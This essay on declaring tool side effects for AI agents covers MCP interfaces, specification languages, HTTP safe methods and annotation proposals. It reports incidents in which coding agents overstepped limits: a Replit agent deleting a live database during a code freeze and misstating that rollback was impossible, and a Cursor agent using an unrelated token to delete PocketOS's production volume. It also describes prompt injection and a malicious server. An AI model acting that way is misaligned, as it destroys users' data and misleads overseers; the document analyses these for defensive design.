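# Declaring forbidden side effects in tool interfaces for autonomous agents

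## Tools, side effects and what an agent can see of them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model on its own only produces text. It can write an email, for example, but an ordinary program has to send it. A tool is a program that the agent can call by name to take such an action. Common tools write files, query databases, run commands or search the web.

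An agent is given a tool's interface without the code behind it. The interface consists of a name, a plain-language description, a schema listing the arguments and sometimes a few annotations about the tool's behaviour. Developers describe what the tool does because a caller needs to know that to choose it, but they seldom state what it doesn't do, such as access the network or delete anything. A human programmer can often make up for the omission by reading the source or trying the tool on a copy, but an agent usually has little beyond the interface.

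Brooker, like many programmers, calls every change that a program makes to the outside world a side effect. For agents, it helps to distinguish effects from side effects. An effect is any change a call makes, or any information it reads or sends out, beyond computing its result. A side effect is an effect that the caller did not ask for. A file-writing tool is supposed to change the file, so the concern is any other effect the call has.

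### One tool call from start to finish

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for exchanging tool descriptions and calls. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the project is now under the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026). *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting agents to outside resources. The project's own release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

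MCP divides the work between servers and hosts. A server is a program that supplies tools, and it may run on the user's machine or someone else's. The host is the application the user works in, such as a code editor or a chat program. It runs the model, keeps the conversation, forwards tool calls and can ask the user for approval.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a test for a login page, and the agent has a tool called `write_file`. The tool comes from Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, a paper from Brown University, and its entire description is "Writes `content` to file at `path`". With the message names from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the call goes like this:

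1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` message, and the server answers with an entry for each tool. The entry for `write_file` holds the name, the one-line description and a schema with two text arguments, `path` and `content`.
2. The host puts these entries into the model's input together with the user's request. OpenAI's models receive them inside the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as OpenAI's *Function calling* explains. To the model, a tool description is more text to read.
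3. The model picks `write_file` and emits a structured request containing the tool's name, a path such as `tests/test_login.py` and the text of the new test. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
4. The host parses the request. It can compare the request with a policy, or pause and show it to the user. If nothing stands in the way, it sends the server a `tools/call` message.
5. The server runs the code behind `write_file` with those arguments. Whatever the tool does to files, networks or databases, it does now.
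6. The server returns a result, perhaps a line confirming the write. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model answers the user without calling another tool.

The model reads the tool's entry before the call and the result after it, but it can't see the code that runs in between. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that Claude "never receives your implementation", only the schema and the result. The server's developer controls both, and if the developer leaves an effect out of both, nothing the model reads during the call will show that it happened.

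An agent with access to the file system could open the source code of a server installed on the same machine. But the agent loop doesn't provide that code, and a proprietary server's source may be unavailable. People have similar difficulty. Adam and colleagues describe inspecting a tool's code as laborious and sometimes impossible.

The server also lacks information, but of a different kind. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server gets only the information it needs. This protects privacy, but it also means the server cannot determine whether the file it is writing belongs to a public hobby project or to a bank. The server has the details of what the tool does, the host has the details of what the user cares about, and a short description of the tool connects the two.

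The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the host show the arguments before sending them, to prevent data leaks. For `write_file`, the user would see a path and the text of a test, find both in order and approve. The approval prompt shows the tool's inputs but can't show an effect that nobody told the host about. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, so the application usually isn't notified of the call until it has finished.

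MCP does not compare a tool's code with its description. Bühler and colleagues point out that the protocol defines only messages and roles, and leaves safety to application developers.

### What write_file also does

In outline, the code behind the Brown team's tool is this:

```
write_file(path, content):
    report to the metrics service: tool name, length of content
    open the file at path, emptying it if it already exists
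    write content into it
```

The user asked for a test file at `tests/test_login.py`, so creating that file is the requested effect. The metrics record is a side effect because neither the user nor the model asked for it, and it is undisclosed because the interface doesn't mention it. If the developer had added "reports usage statistics" to the description, the record would still be a side effect, but it would be disclosed, and a host could then keep the tool away from sensitive work. Adam and colleagues likewise argue that protections that do not rely on the model's judgement can be built only if the tool's description is accurate.

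The record that `write_file` transmits contains the tool's name and a number of bytes, but none of the text. Hardly anyone would object to this on an open-source project, but on a closed-source one the team counts it as a possible leak of private data, and the user cannot easily vet what the tool transmits or where it goes. The team made up the example, though they modelled a version of it on a data leak in OpenClaw, an agent program. The example is useful because the file appears with the right contents, so no test of whether `write_file` does its job would reveal the problem.

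Emptying an existing file is harder to classify. Many programmers would expect a tool that writes a file to do this, while others might expect it to return an error or add the new text at the end. The model can't tell from the description which will happen, and if it picks a path already in use, the old contents are lost. The developer was just keeping the description short, not hiding anything.

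Developers can also introduce undisclosed effects by following good advice. OpenAI's guide recommends merging functions that an application always calls in sequence. For example, if `mark_location()` always follows `query_location()`, the developer should move the marking into the query function. This spares the model a decision, but it produces a function that has "query" in its name and changes stored data, and the model can't detect this unless somebody revises the description. The same guide proposes an "intern test" for tool definitions, which asks whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. `write_file` passes this test, yet an intern could use it correctly without ever learning of the metrics service.

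### Misdescribed tools and misused tools

Harm can start with a tool that does more than its interface states, as `write_file` does. Developers can create such a tool through carelessness, or a much worse one through malice. Bühler and colleagues reprint the code of a purported Google Maps server with innocuous descriptions. Its function for looking up a place builds a different network address from character codes and sends the request there instead of to Google. They add that many MCP servers run on the user's machine with all of the agent's privileges, so a tool described as looking up restaurants may also be able to read the user's files.

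An agent can also cause harm by calling a tool that works as described at the wrong moment or with the wrong arguments. Removing the metrics line from `write_file` would not prevent this. In one of the Brown team's scenarios, a developer asks for an API key (a password for programs) to be saved in a settings file in the current project. The model guesses the wrong directory, and the tool writes the file there, exactly as its description says it will. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* lists calling the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong parameters, among the ordinary errors agents may make. Attackers can also cause such errors through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

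In the best-known case of this sort, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

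When Lemkin questioned it, the agent generated an account of having panicked at empty query results. This account is weak evidence about the cause, because the same agent had told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. Neither report describes a tool doing anything other than what the agent asked. The agent had the power to delete, its instructions forbade it, and no mechanism enforced the prohibition. Replit's remedies fit that reading. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

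A similar deletion occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at its cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules.

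Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, and Railway's API accepted it as it would have accepted a request from a deployment script. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task needed. Railway recovered the data.

PocketOS is a less clear case than Replit. The operation's name, `volumeDelete`, accurately describes deleting a volume. But a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately and made the backups look unavailable. A caller could not have learned either fact from the operation's name, so even a careful agent might have underestimated the damage. (Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.) The agent also bypassed the narrower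 tools Railway offers to agents and sent a raw web request. The developer of a general command-line tool could not truthfully promise that it will never delete a database.

The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. If a tool is misdescribed, somebody has to compare its interface with its code, or confine the code so that the difference does no harm. When a tool is misused, its interface may be accurate, and avoiding harm depends on whether the model and the host act on it. Better wording would probably not have saved Lemkin's database, since the prohibition was already stated plainly. Reliable information about what each tool cannot do might have helped more, because the host could then have offered the agent only tools that never touch the live database during the freeze.

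The `write_file` example is a fair argument for developers also stating in the interface what a tool must not do. A metrics call doesn't contradict a description that omits the network, but it does contradict "makes no network connections". Somebody could catch the tool breaking that statement, and a host could keep proprietary code away from any tool that lacks it. However, the list of things a tool will not do has no natural end, and tool definitions take up room in the model's limited input. OpenAI charges for that room and suggests shorter descriptions to developers who run out of it. A false assurance could also do more damage than no assurance if a host relaxes its checks because of it. A developer who forgot the metrics call while writing the description may well forget it again while writing the assurance, so the assurance would need more than the developer's word to be reliable.

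## How to state that a tool will not do something

In the 1960s, artificial intelligence researchers ran into the problem of listing everything an action doesn't change, and called it the frame problem. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were writing logical rules that a program could use to work out the results of its actions. In one example, a person looks up a phone number and then dials it. The rules covered the effects of looking up and dialling, but McCarthy and Hayes couldn't prove that a conversation would follow, because the rules didn't rule out the telephone disappearing during the lookup. They had to add a rule that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number. With n actions and m changeable facts, they might have needed mn such rules. A server with 20 tools on a computer with 100,000 files would need two million for the files alone.

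They also proposed solving this by listing the facts that an action changes and presuming that all others stay the same. Planning programs adopted this convention. STRIPS, an early one, represents an action by the conditions it needs and the effects it produces. *Contract2Tool* (2026) applies the same format to agents' tools and tries to learn the conditions and effects from evidence about each tool. But the convention leads to errors when the list is incomplete. If a learning program compared a project folder before and after a run of `write_file`, it would record one new file but miss the message to the metrics service, and a planner would then presume that no message was sent.

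### Naming what may change

Programmers who prove their code correct use the same remedy. The Java Modeling Language (JML) lets them attach conditions to a piece of Java code. These two lines, for a method that adds one to a counter, come from the tutorial of OpenJML, a program that checks such conditions:

```
//@ assignable counter1;
//@ ensures counter1 == 1 + \old(counter1);
```

The `ensures` line gives the result, a counter one higher than its old value. The `assignable` line allows the method to write to `counter1` but to no other memory that existed before the call. Without this line, the checker can't prove that a second counter, `counter2`, keeps its value, even though the method's code never touches it. Like an agent choosing a tool, the checker works from the specification and not from the code. The programmer could add a line stating that `counter2` is unchanged, but the tutorial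 rejects this as a general technique because it would take a line for every variable the caller can see, including some the method can't see. A tool developer would have the same problem trying to list all of a user's files and accounts that a tool leaves unchanged.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, has a `modifies` clause for the purpose:

```
method M()
  modifies `i
```

Here `M` belongs to an object with six fields and may change only the field `i`. The Dafny manual also shows a longer version, which permits changes to the whole object and then declares the other five fields unchanged. Anyone who later adds a seventh field has to remember to add it to that list, whereas the shorter clause already forbids changes to it.

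Separation logic, a method for reasoning about programs that change data in memory, turns the idea into a rule of inference. In the example below, each line gives the memory before a command, the command, and the memory after it. `x ↦ 0` means that x points to a memory cell holding 0, and the star means "and, in a separate cell":

```
from   {x ↦ 0}           [x] = 1   {x ↦ 1}
infer  {x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 7}   [x] = 1   {x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 7}
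```

This is the frame rule, which O'Hearn explains in *Separation Logic* is named as a tribute to the frame problem. The inference is sound because the upper line must mention every existing cell that the command touches, called the command's footprint, so everything outside the footprint stays the same. Without the star, x and y could be two names for one cell, and writing to x would then change y as well. Files have the same problem, since a symbolic link can give one file a second name in a different folder.

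JML and Dafny differ in how they interpret omitted and repeated clauses. A JML method without an `assignable` clause may change anything, while a Dafny method without a `modifies` clause may change nothing that existed before the call. MCP's optional annotations default to the least safe values when a developer omits them. In JML, `assignable i` followed by `assignable j` permits changes to neither variable, because each clause must hold on its own. Dafny combines repeated `modifies` clauses, so a method may change anything that either one lists. A format for tool interfaces would have to define such rules explicitly, because plain English leaves them ambiguous.

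### Bounds and forbidden lists

Let E be the set of all effects under consideration, A the effects a call actually has, D the declared bound and F the forbidden set. A developer or user can then impose either of two conditions:

- A ⊆ D: every actual effect lies within the bound.
- A ∩ F = ∅: no actual effect is a forbidden one.

If E is fixed and F is everything in E outside D, a call avoids F exactly when it stays within D.

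The bound A ⊆ D and the forbidden-list condition A ∩ F = ∅ give different results when somebody invents a new kind of effect, n, that is in neither D nor F because whoever wrote them had never heard of it. A call that causes n violates the bound but satisfies the forbidden-list condition, so the forbidden list silently permits effects its writer failed to foresee. Security engineers generally prefer to err toward excluding such effects, as the bound does, a principle they call fail-safe defaults.

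*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says a tool has an undeclared side effect if it has any effect that its description doesn't disclose. The paper's example is a weather tool that also saves the queried city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. This definition treats the description as a bound on the tool's effects, so anything left out counts as excluded, even if the developer never said so. That's a reasonable standard for judging descriptions, but it would be risky for a host to assume that developers follow it.

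A list of forbidden effects doesn't cover new kinds of effect unless someone adds them. Forbidding everything except the declared effects does cover them, which makes it equivalent to a complete list of what the tool may do. Forbidding a category such as "network connections" falls between the two, since it covers protocols that nobody has invented yet but not new effects outside the category. *Classifying Capabilities* (2026), a paper on tracking effects in a programming language's types, finds that two earlier systems can exclude a finite number of named effects, or everything unnamed, but can't exclude an open-ended category while allowing everything else. The language Flix has a form of effect exclusion, in which a function accepts any effects except a given set.

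A bound excludes only effects that belong to E. Dafny's `modifies` clause, for example, concerns memory, so a method with an empty clause can still print text to the screen unless the programmer turns on a separate check. Tool interfaces can be misread in the same way. If the footprint of `write_file` were "writes the file at `path`", a developer could say that it covers only files, so the metrics message doesn't breach it. To exclude the message, the interface needs a closing statement such as "and has no other effects of any kind". Without that, a bound can fail to exclude a new kind of effect as easily as a forbidden list can.

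### Both conditions applied to write_file

Suppose the bound for `write_file` is "writes the file at `path`, and nothing else", and the forbidden list is opening network connections, deleting files and starting other programs. Some of the effects below are in the current code, and others depend on the arguments or on a later version.

| Effect of the call | Within the bound? | On the forbidden list? |
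|---|---|---|
| Creates the requested test file | Yes | No |
| Reports usage to the metrics service | No | Yes |
| Copies the text into the agent's long-term memory | No | No |
| Empties a file that already exists at `path` | Yes | No |
| Writes to another project because the model supplied that path | Yes | No |

Both conditions forbid the metrics message, but the list does so only because its writer thought of networks. The copy in the agent's memory is the new kind of effect. Someone writing the list before agents had long-term memories would have had no reason to mention them, so text from a confidential project could turn up in a later conversation.

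Neither condition detects the emptied file. More specific terms would fix this, because a bound of "creates a file at `path`" would exclude overwriting, whereas "writes" includes it.

The file in the wrong project is a different case because the bound depends on the call's arguments. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) write footprints as patterns that can include arguments. Their calendar tool `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, and `find_events` reads `event:*`, where the star stands for any event. In that notation, `write_file` writes `file:{path}`. Under this pattern, a call can change only one file, but the model chooses which one.

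Protecting the other project requires both the bound and a prohibition. For a call with arguments x, let A(x) be the actual effects, D(x) the bound, and F the forbidden effects. If A(x) ⊆ D(x) and D(x) ∩ F = ∅, then A(x) ∩ F = ∅. The developer is responsible for the first premise, and the host can check the second before the call because it has both the arguments and the user's rules. This works without the developer knowing which files the user cares about or the host seeing the code. If F is "any write outside the project", the check passes for the path `tests/test_login.py` and fails for `../billing/settings.env`.

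The check has to apply to the file itself, not just the text of its path, because a symbolic link inside `tests` could lead the tool out of the project. JML evaluates the expressions in an `assignable` clause before the method runs, so callers can work out the possible effects in advance. A host would likewise have to resolve the path first, then make sure nobody redirects it before the write.

Checking a tool's footprint at each call also gives much better answers than checking it only at installation. Kovalenko and Redchych replace an argument that is still unknown with a wildcard, so before the model has picked a path, the footprint of `write_file` is `file:*`, which overlaps with almost any prohibition on writing files. A host that checks tools only at installation would have to either reject `write_file` or let it write anywhere.

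### Promises, prohibitions and grants

The sentence "This tool does not write outside the project" is ambiguous. It can be a promise by the tool's author, a prohibition by the user or operator, or a description of the power the tool has been granted. People confuse the three, which matters because different parties can break each one.

A promise that a tool will not do something is a claim about the tool's code. The tool's developer can break it by lying, making a mistake or shipping an update, and so can the developer of any library the tool uses. The model can't break it, because the promise is supposed to hold for any arguments the model passes. If an unusual path makes the tool write outside the project, the promise was false from the start.

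A prohibition applies to an outcome, whichever tool causes it. An agent can violate one using a tool that does exactly what its description says, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database during a code freeze. In such a case, the developer of the deletion tool has broken no promise and may not have known about the prohibition.

A grant determines what a tool is able to do. If the operating system gives the tool's process write access only to the project folder, an attempt to write elsewhere fails. The process can get past that limit only if the operating system has a flaw or an administrator changes the settings. A more common problem is that people make grants too broad. The token in the PocketOS incident covered the whole Railway account, so the deletion broke the project's safety rules without exceeding the grant.

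In Dafny, a verified language, a method's `modifies` clause states which existing objects the method may change. Callers can rely on this clause because the prover rejects any method body that violates it. An agent's tool comes with no such prover. The phrase "read-only" in its description does not limit what the tool can do, so the host has only the developer's promise that the tool will not make changes.

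### What counts as an effect

Whoever writes a bound also has to decide what it should count, and the clearest example is whether to include reads. Dafny lets methods read any memory by default, which does no harm when the aim is to prove what a program changes. For an agent, reading can be harmful because a tool's result goes to the model, which may pass it on to another tool. A tool's bound should therefore cover reads as well as writes. Kovalenko and Redchych use footprints that list both, but they use them to check that an agent reads a record before changing it and to find redundant reads.

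Specification languages differ on whether a promise not to change something also rules out temporary changes. In Dafny, a method that writes to a forbidden field violates its `modifies` clause even if it later restores the old value. ACSL, a specification language for C, allows the write if the original value is back by the end. I think the stricter rule suits tools better on shared machines, because other programs may be running in the meantime. For example, a tool that briefly opens a firewall exposes the machine until it closes it again.

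Time and money are harder to rule out because every call uses some of both. Shi and colleagues therefore count resource use as an undeclared side effect only above a threshold, such as when a file-search tool first builds an index of the entire disk. Kovalenko and Redchych instead consider consequences, and put paying for an order in the same class as deleting data because the user can't undo either. Sending an email belongs there too, although it only adds a message to the mailbox.

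Nearly every server keeps logs, so if "read-only" ruled out every side effect, the label would be false for almost every tool that carries it. The designers of the web chose a looser definition for this reason.

### Safe methods on the web

Every request that a browser sends to a website includes a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or DELETE to remove something. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), the current standard, classes GET and three other methods as "safe", meaning that their defined purpose is essentially read-only. A client that uses one does not request or expect any change on the server.

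The HTTP standard allows a server to cause side effects while handling a safe request, because the client didn't request them and so isn't accountable for them. For example, writing a log entry counts as safe even if the log eventually fills the disk and crashes the server. Following an advertisement can also be safe, even though it may charge the advertiser's account. The idea goes back to HTTP/1.0. Its text on the subject, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, acknowledges that nobody can ensure that a server has no side effects when it answers a GET request.

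So the label "safe" determines who is to blame if a file is deleted, but it doesn't restore the file. The standard still expects software to act on the label, whose stated purpose is to let search engines crawl the web and browsers fetch pages in advance on the assumption that this will cause no harm.

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by loading links before the user clicked on them. The software company 37Signals soon found that the program was triggering deletion links in its web applications, according to *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005). A few customers complained of deleted accounts, and the company blocked the accelerator within half an hour of finding the cause. Confirmation prompts didn't help because preloading a link bypassed them, as *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) noted.

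Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links containing a question mark as a precaution, because Google assumed that links that performed actions such as deletion would normally contain one. She acknowledged that the assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37Signals, agreed that deletions should technically have been buttons rather than links, but pointed out that many sites didn't follow the standard.

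In *Breaking the Web We Have*, the programmer Ian Bicking blamed Google regardless of what the standard said. He argued that developers had used links for deletion partly because HTML gave them no way to make an ordinary link send anything other than a GET request, and that a rule saying GET "shouldn't" have side effects didn't mean it couldn't. One commenter replied that ignoring a "should" is allowed but invites problems between programs. The 2022 standard requires the site's owner to disable an action like `page?do=delete` when it is requested with a safe method.

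Bicking had the stronger argument about what Google should have done. Under the standard, following a link was supposed to be harmless, but the sites had never individually declared that theirs were. Google could have checked whether sites followed the standard before relying on it at scale. Bicking mentions that Mozilla's browser also fetched pages in advance, but mainly where a site's author, who knew what the link did, had marked it for that purpose. According to Bicking's *Google at it again*, a later release of the accelerator followed "delete this" links again.

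The label has remained in use despite all this because it saves so much work. A crawler can visit millions of sites without reading a description of each. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has extended the label to a new method, QUERY, which carries a request body as POST does but is safe by definition. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* lists QUERY as RFC 10008.

### Stating prohibitions as well as a bound

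"Makes no network connections" can be worth stating even when a tool's bound already rules them out. A host that wants to keep private code off the network needs to know whether the tool makes connections. Without the direct statement, somebody has to read every entry in the bound and know that none of them involves a connection. The statement is also easier to test, because a tester can watch for one kind of effect without first listing all the legitimate ones.

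Unlike a bound, which belongs to a single tool, a prohibition can also apply across tools. An operator with fifty tools can write "never contact anyone outside the company" once. Kovalenko and Redchych make this point about effect classes, where "confirm before any destructive call" is the same policy for a calendar and for a shop.

The best argument, to my mind the decisive one for long-lived tools, concerns updates.

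Suppose the developer of `write_file` widens the bound in version 2 to include a cache, and in version 3 to include the metrics service. Each version's bound is accurate, but a user who approved version 1 now has a tool that connects to the network. A separate prohibition on network connections would expose the change, because a program could detect that the new bound overlaps with it. Dafny has a stricter rule for method overrides, where the new method's `modifies` set must be a subset of the original's. Hosts could apply the same subset check to tool updates and ask the user again whenever a bound grows.

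A prohibition only works if it stays in force after the tool is updated. A developer who expands what the tool may do can delete the prohibition from its description in the same edit. Prohibitions are therefore more durable in the host's settings, which the user or operator controls, than in the tool's description.

Having both a bound and a prohibition has drawbacks. The two can conflict, as when a bound includes `file:*` and a prohibition rules out writing outside the project, so the format needs a rule for which one takes precedence. Giving precedence to the prohibition is the cautious choice, and leaves D minus F as the permitted set. It can also be unclear which effects a category covers. If `write_file` saves a file in a folder that another program copies to the cloud, the text reaches the network even though the tool never opened a connection.

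A short list of prohibitions can also mislead by looking complete. Someone who reads that a tool deletes nothing and starts no programs may conclude that its author covered every important risk. The risk of misleading readers grows when a developer shortens the description to save room. Cutting an entry from a bound makes it stricter and at worst causes a false alarm, whereas cutting one from a forbidden list makes the list laxer, and the omitted effect raises no alarm. This is a good reason to make the bound the main statement in a tool's interface and to add prohibitions only for the few categories that users and hosts ask about.

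## What agent tools declare today

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four optional true-or-false fields that a developer can use to describe a tool's effects. They entered the standard in March 2025 as part of a group called tool annotations. The project's maintainers explain the four fields in a March 2026 post on the MCP blog. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified, and `destructiveHint` whether its changes can delete or overwrite things rather than only add to them. `idempotentHint` indicates whether a host can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. `openWorldHint` indicates whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does, or stays within a closed domain.

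One value of each field is a declared non-effect:

| Setting | What the tool supposedly won't do | Default if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Modify its environment | `false` |
| `destructiveHint: false` | Delete or overwrite anything when it makes changes | `true` |
| `idempotentHint: true` | Have a further effect if called again with the same arguments | `false` |
| `openWorldHint: false` | Interact with anything outside a closed domain | `true` |

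The opposite value means that the tool may have the effect. Each of the four annotations defaults to that value, so a host should assume that a tool without annotations may change or destroy things and contact outsiders.

These categories are broad. `readOnlyHint: true` rules out changes, but not reading private data or sending it somewhere. A web search tool can accurately be marked both read-only and open-world, even though every query reveals something about the user to an outside company.

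### The annotations for write_file

With the metrics call still in its code, `write_file` should carry these annotations:

```
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

The tool is destructive because it empties any file already at `path`. It isn't idempotent because a repeated call doesn't change the file again but sends a second record to the metrics service. These four values are also the defaults, so declaring them gives a host that follows the standard no new information.

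A developer who thought only about files would probably set `idempotentHint` to true and `openWorldHint` to false, and both settings would be wrong. The maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean outside the company's network or outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs. If the metrics service belonged to the same company, a developer could easily defend the `openWorldHint` setting by arguing that the tool never leaves its closed domain.

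Now suppose the developer removes the metrics call. `idempotentHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false` become accurate, and a host that believes them has learned something useful. But several other true statements about the tool still have no field:

- It sends nothing about the file to anyone. `openWorldHint: false` comes closest, but it describes the parties a tool deals with, not where information goes.
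- It changes no file except the one at `path`. The fields hold only true or false, so they can't express a footprint such as `file:{path}`.
- It can overwrite a file but never removes one. `destructiveHint: true` covers emptying a text file and deleting a company's database alike.
- It starts no other programs and keeps no copy of the text.

The developer could put all of this in the tool's description for a model to read, but a host couldn't reliably turn free text into a rule.

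The fields also give little information about how to recover from a mistake. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that `idempotentHint` can mark a call as safe to retry but provides no key for the server to recognise the retry. No field describes how to undo a call or check whether it took effect. At PocketOS, an accurate `destructiveHint` would have marked `volumeDelete` as dangerous but would not have shown that the API lacked the website's 48-hour delay.

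### Whether an untrusted hint is worth having

Before MCP adopted the fields, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, reviewed the original proposal and wrote that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted. But he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". The client is the part of a host that talks to a server. A malicious server can set `readOnlyHint: true` and delete the user's files anyway. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even `title`, which only holds a display name.

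The Model Context Protocol's maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint. The July 2026 specification still requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Beyond that, how much a host can rely on the hints depends on what is known about the server.

The defaults strengthen Spahr-Summers's objection. Because a host assumes the worst by default, only reassuring values can change its behavior, and a dishonest server would choose those values. The hints are more useful when the server is trusted. The maintainers give the example of a company that runs its own servers behind a login and could reasonably base policy on their annotations. They also suggest combining hints with other evidence, so that one wrong value doesn't decide the outcome. To guarantee that a tool can't leak data, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, which limits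 a program's access to the rest of the system.

The maintainers' post proposes five questions for judging new annotations. The first is what a host would do differently because of the annotation, and the last is whether the annotation is a hint or a contract. The maintainers argue that a proposal whose value depends on the annotation being true requires a contract, and that contracts belong in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

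`readOnlyHint` would have trouble passing this test. Hosts typically use it to skip a confirmation prompt, and the maintainers note that this makes sense only if the host trusts the hint. A declaration such as "Sends nothing about the file to anyone" would do even worse, because people would rely on it mainly for confidential files. Applied strictly, the test would keep most declarations of what a tool does not do out of the annotations.

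A true-or-false field can't enforce anything, as the maintainers rightly say, but a sandbox needs a list of limits to impose, and the tool interface is a natural place to declare them. A declaration could start as a hint and become a contract on any host that can enforce it. The Model Context Protocol project currently assigns declaration and enforcement to different groups. Its security group's charter leaves annotation design to a separate group and run-time enforcement mainly to interceptors, which are components that examine messages between hosts and servers.

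A company that controls both the host and the server can use the existing `_meta` field on MCP tools, which accepts custom keys, instead of waiting for a new field. It could define `com.example/no-egress` and program its host to keep confidential files away from tools that lack the key. Other hosts wouldn't recognise it. The maintainers recommend testing ideas this way before proposing them for the standard.

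### Proposals for more fields

By March 2026, MCP's contributors had filed five formal proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The most developed, Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913), covers trust and sensitivity. Its contributors at GitHub and OpenAI based it on gaps they found while running MCP in production. kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* describes experimental code for it. SEP-1913 would let servers declare how sensitive their data is, where inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call could be. The field for destinations would bring `write_file` closer to declaring that it sends nothing to anyone.

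SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft that it wasn't clear how the annotations would change a client's behavior. The other three proposals each add one field: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

A less formal discussion in the specification's repository comes closer to what `write_file` needs. According to MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), it proposes `sensitiveHint` for access to private data, `egressHint` for the ability to send data out, and `reversibleHint` for effects that can be undone. `egressHint: false` would be almost exactly the statement that `write_file` lacks, and `reversibleHint` might have distinguished PocketOS's two ways of deleting a volume.

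All these fields would still be fixed when the developer writes the tool. Another proposal, SEP-1862, concerns "preflight checks" run before a call. If such a check took the arguments into account, a server could report that one `write_file` call would create a new file and that another would empty an existing one.

By early December 2026, MCP had adopted none of these proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints in the July revision. MCP's official proposal index, in a copy dated 28 November, contains none of the annotation proposals. Their absence doesn't show that the maintainers rejected them, because every proposal listed there is either accepted or final. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, and its authors can revive it if they find one.

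An interest group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies took up the proposals in April. The group's recommendations aren't binding under Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, and a proposal normally needs a working group to sponsor it. The protocol's November roadmap doesn't list hints about tool behaviour among its priorities, and proposals outside those priorities face a longer queue and a higher bar. Review for the next release, due on 30 March 2027, closes in mid-January. New hints therefore seem unlikely before the release planned for September 2027.

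The roadmap does cover a separate set of annotations that label content by intended audience and priority. Most developers haven't adopted them, and the maintainers are considering dropping them, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone proposing a richer vocabulary.

### WebMCP

Websites may soon declare effects too. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft interface that lets a web page offer its functions to AI agents as tools. Its editors work at Microsoft and Google, but it isn't a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard or on track to become one. In minutes from 20 August, W3C (2026) recorded that the community group had begun a wide review and was still waiting for a response from the consortium's architecture group.

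Source code from Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes two relevant hints for WebMCP tools. `readOnly` indicates that a tool "does not modify any state", and `untrustedContent` indicates that its output may include material from users or third parties. Only `readOnly` declares a non-effect. Taken literally, it is stricter than a website's promise under HTTP that GET is safe, because it rules out even writing a log entry. `untrustedContent` discloses a risk, so it can be useful even from a website the host doesn't trust, because a website has little reason to invent the risk and a host that acts on the hint only becomes more careful.

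### How many tools carry annotations

Developers have been slow to use MCP's hints, even within the MCP project. One of the project's official example servers, Everything, has 18 tools. Only one had annotations when the contributor olaservo (2026) proposed adding them to the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. The project merged the change in May 2026, more than a year after the hints entered the standard.

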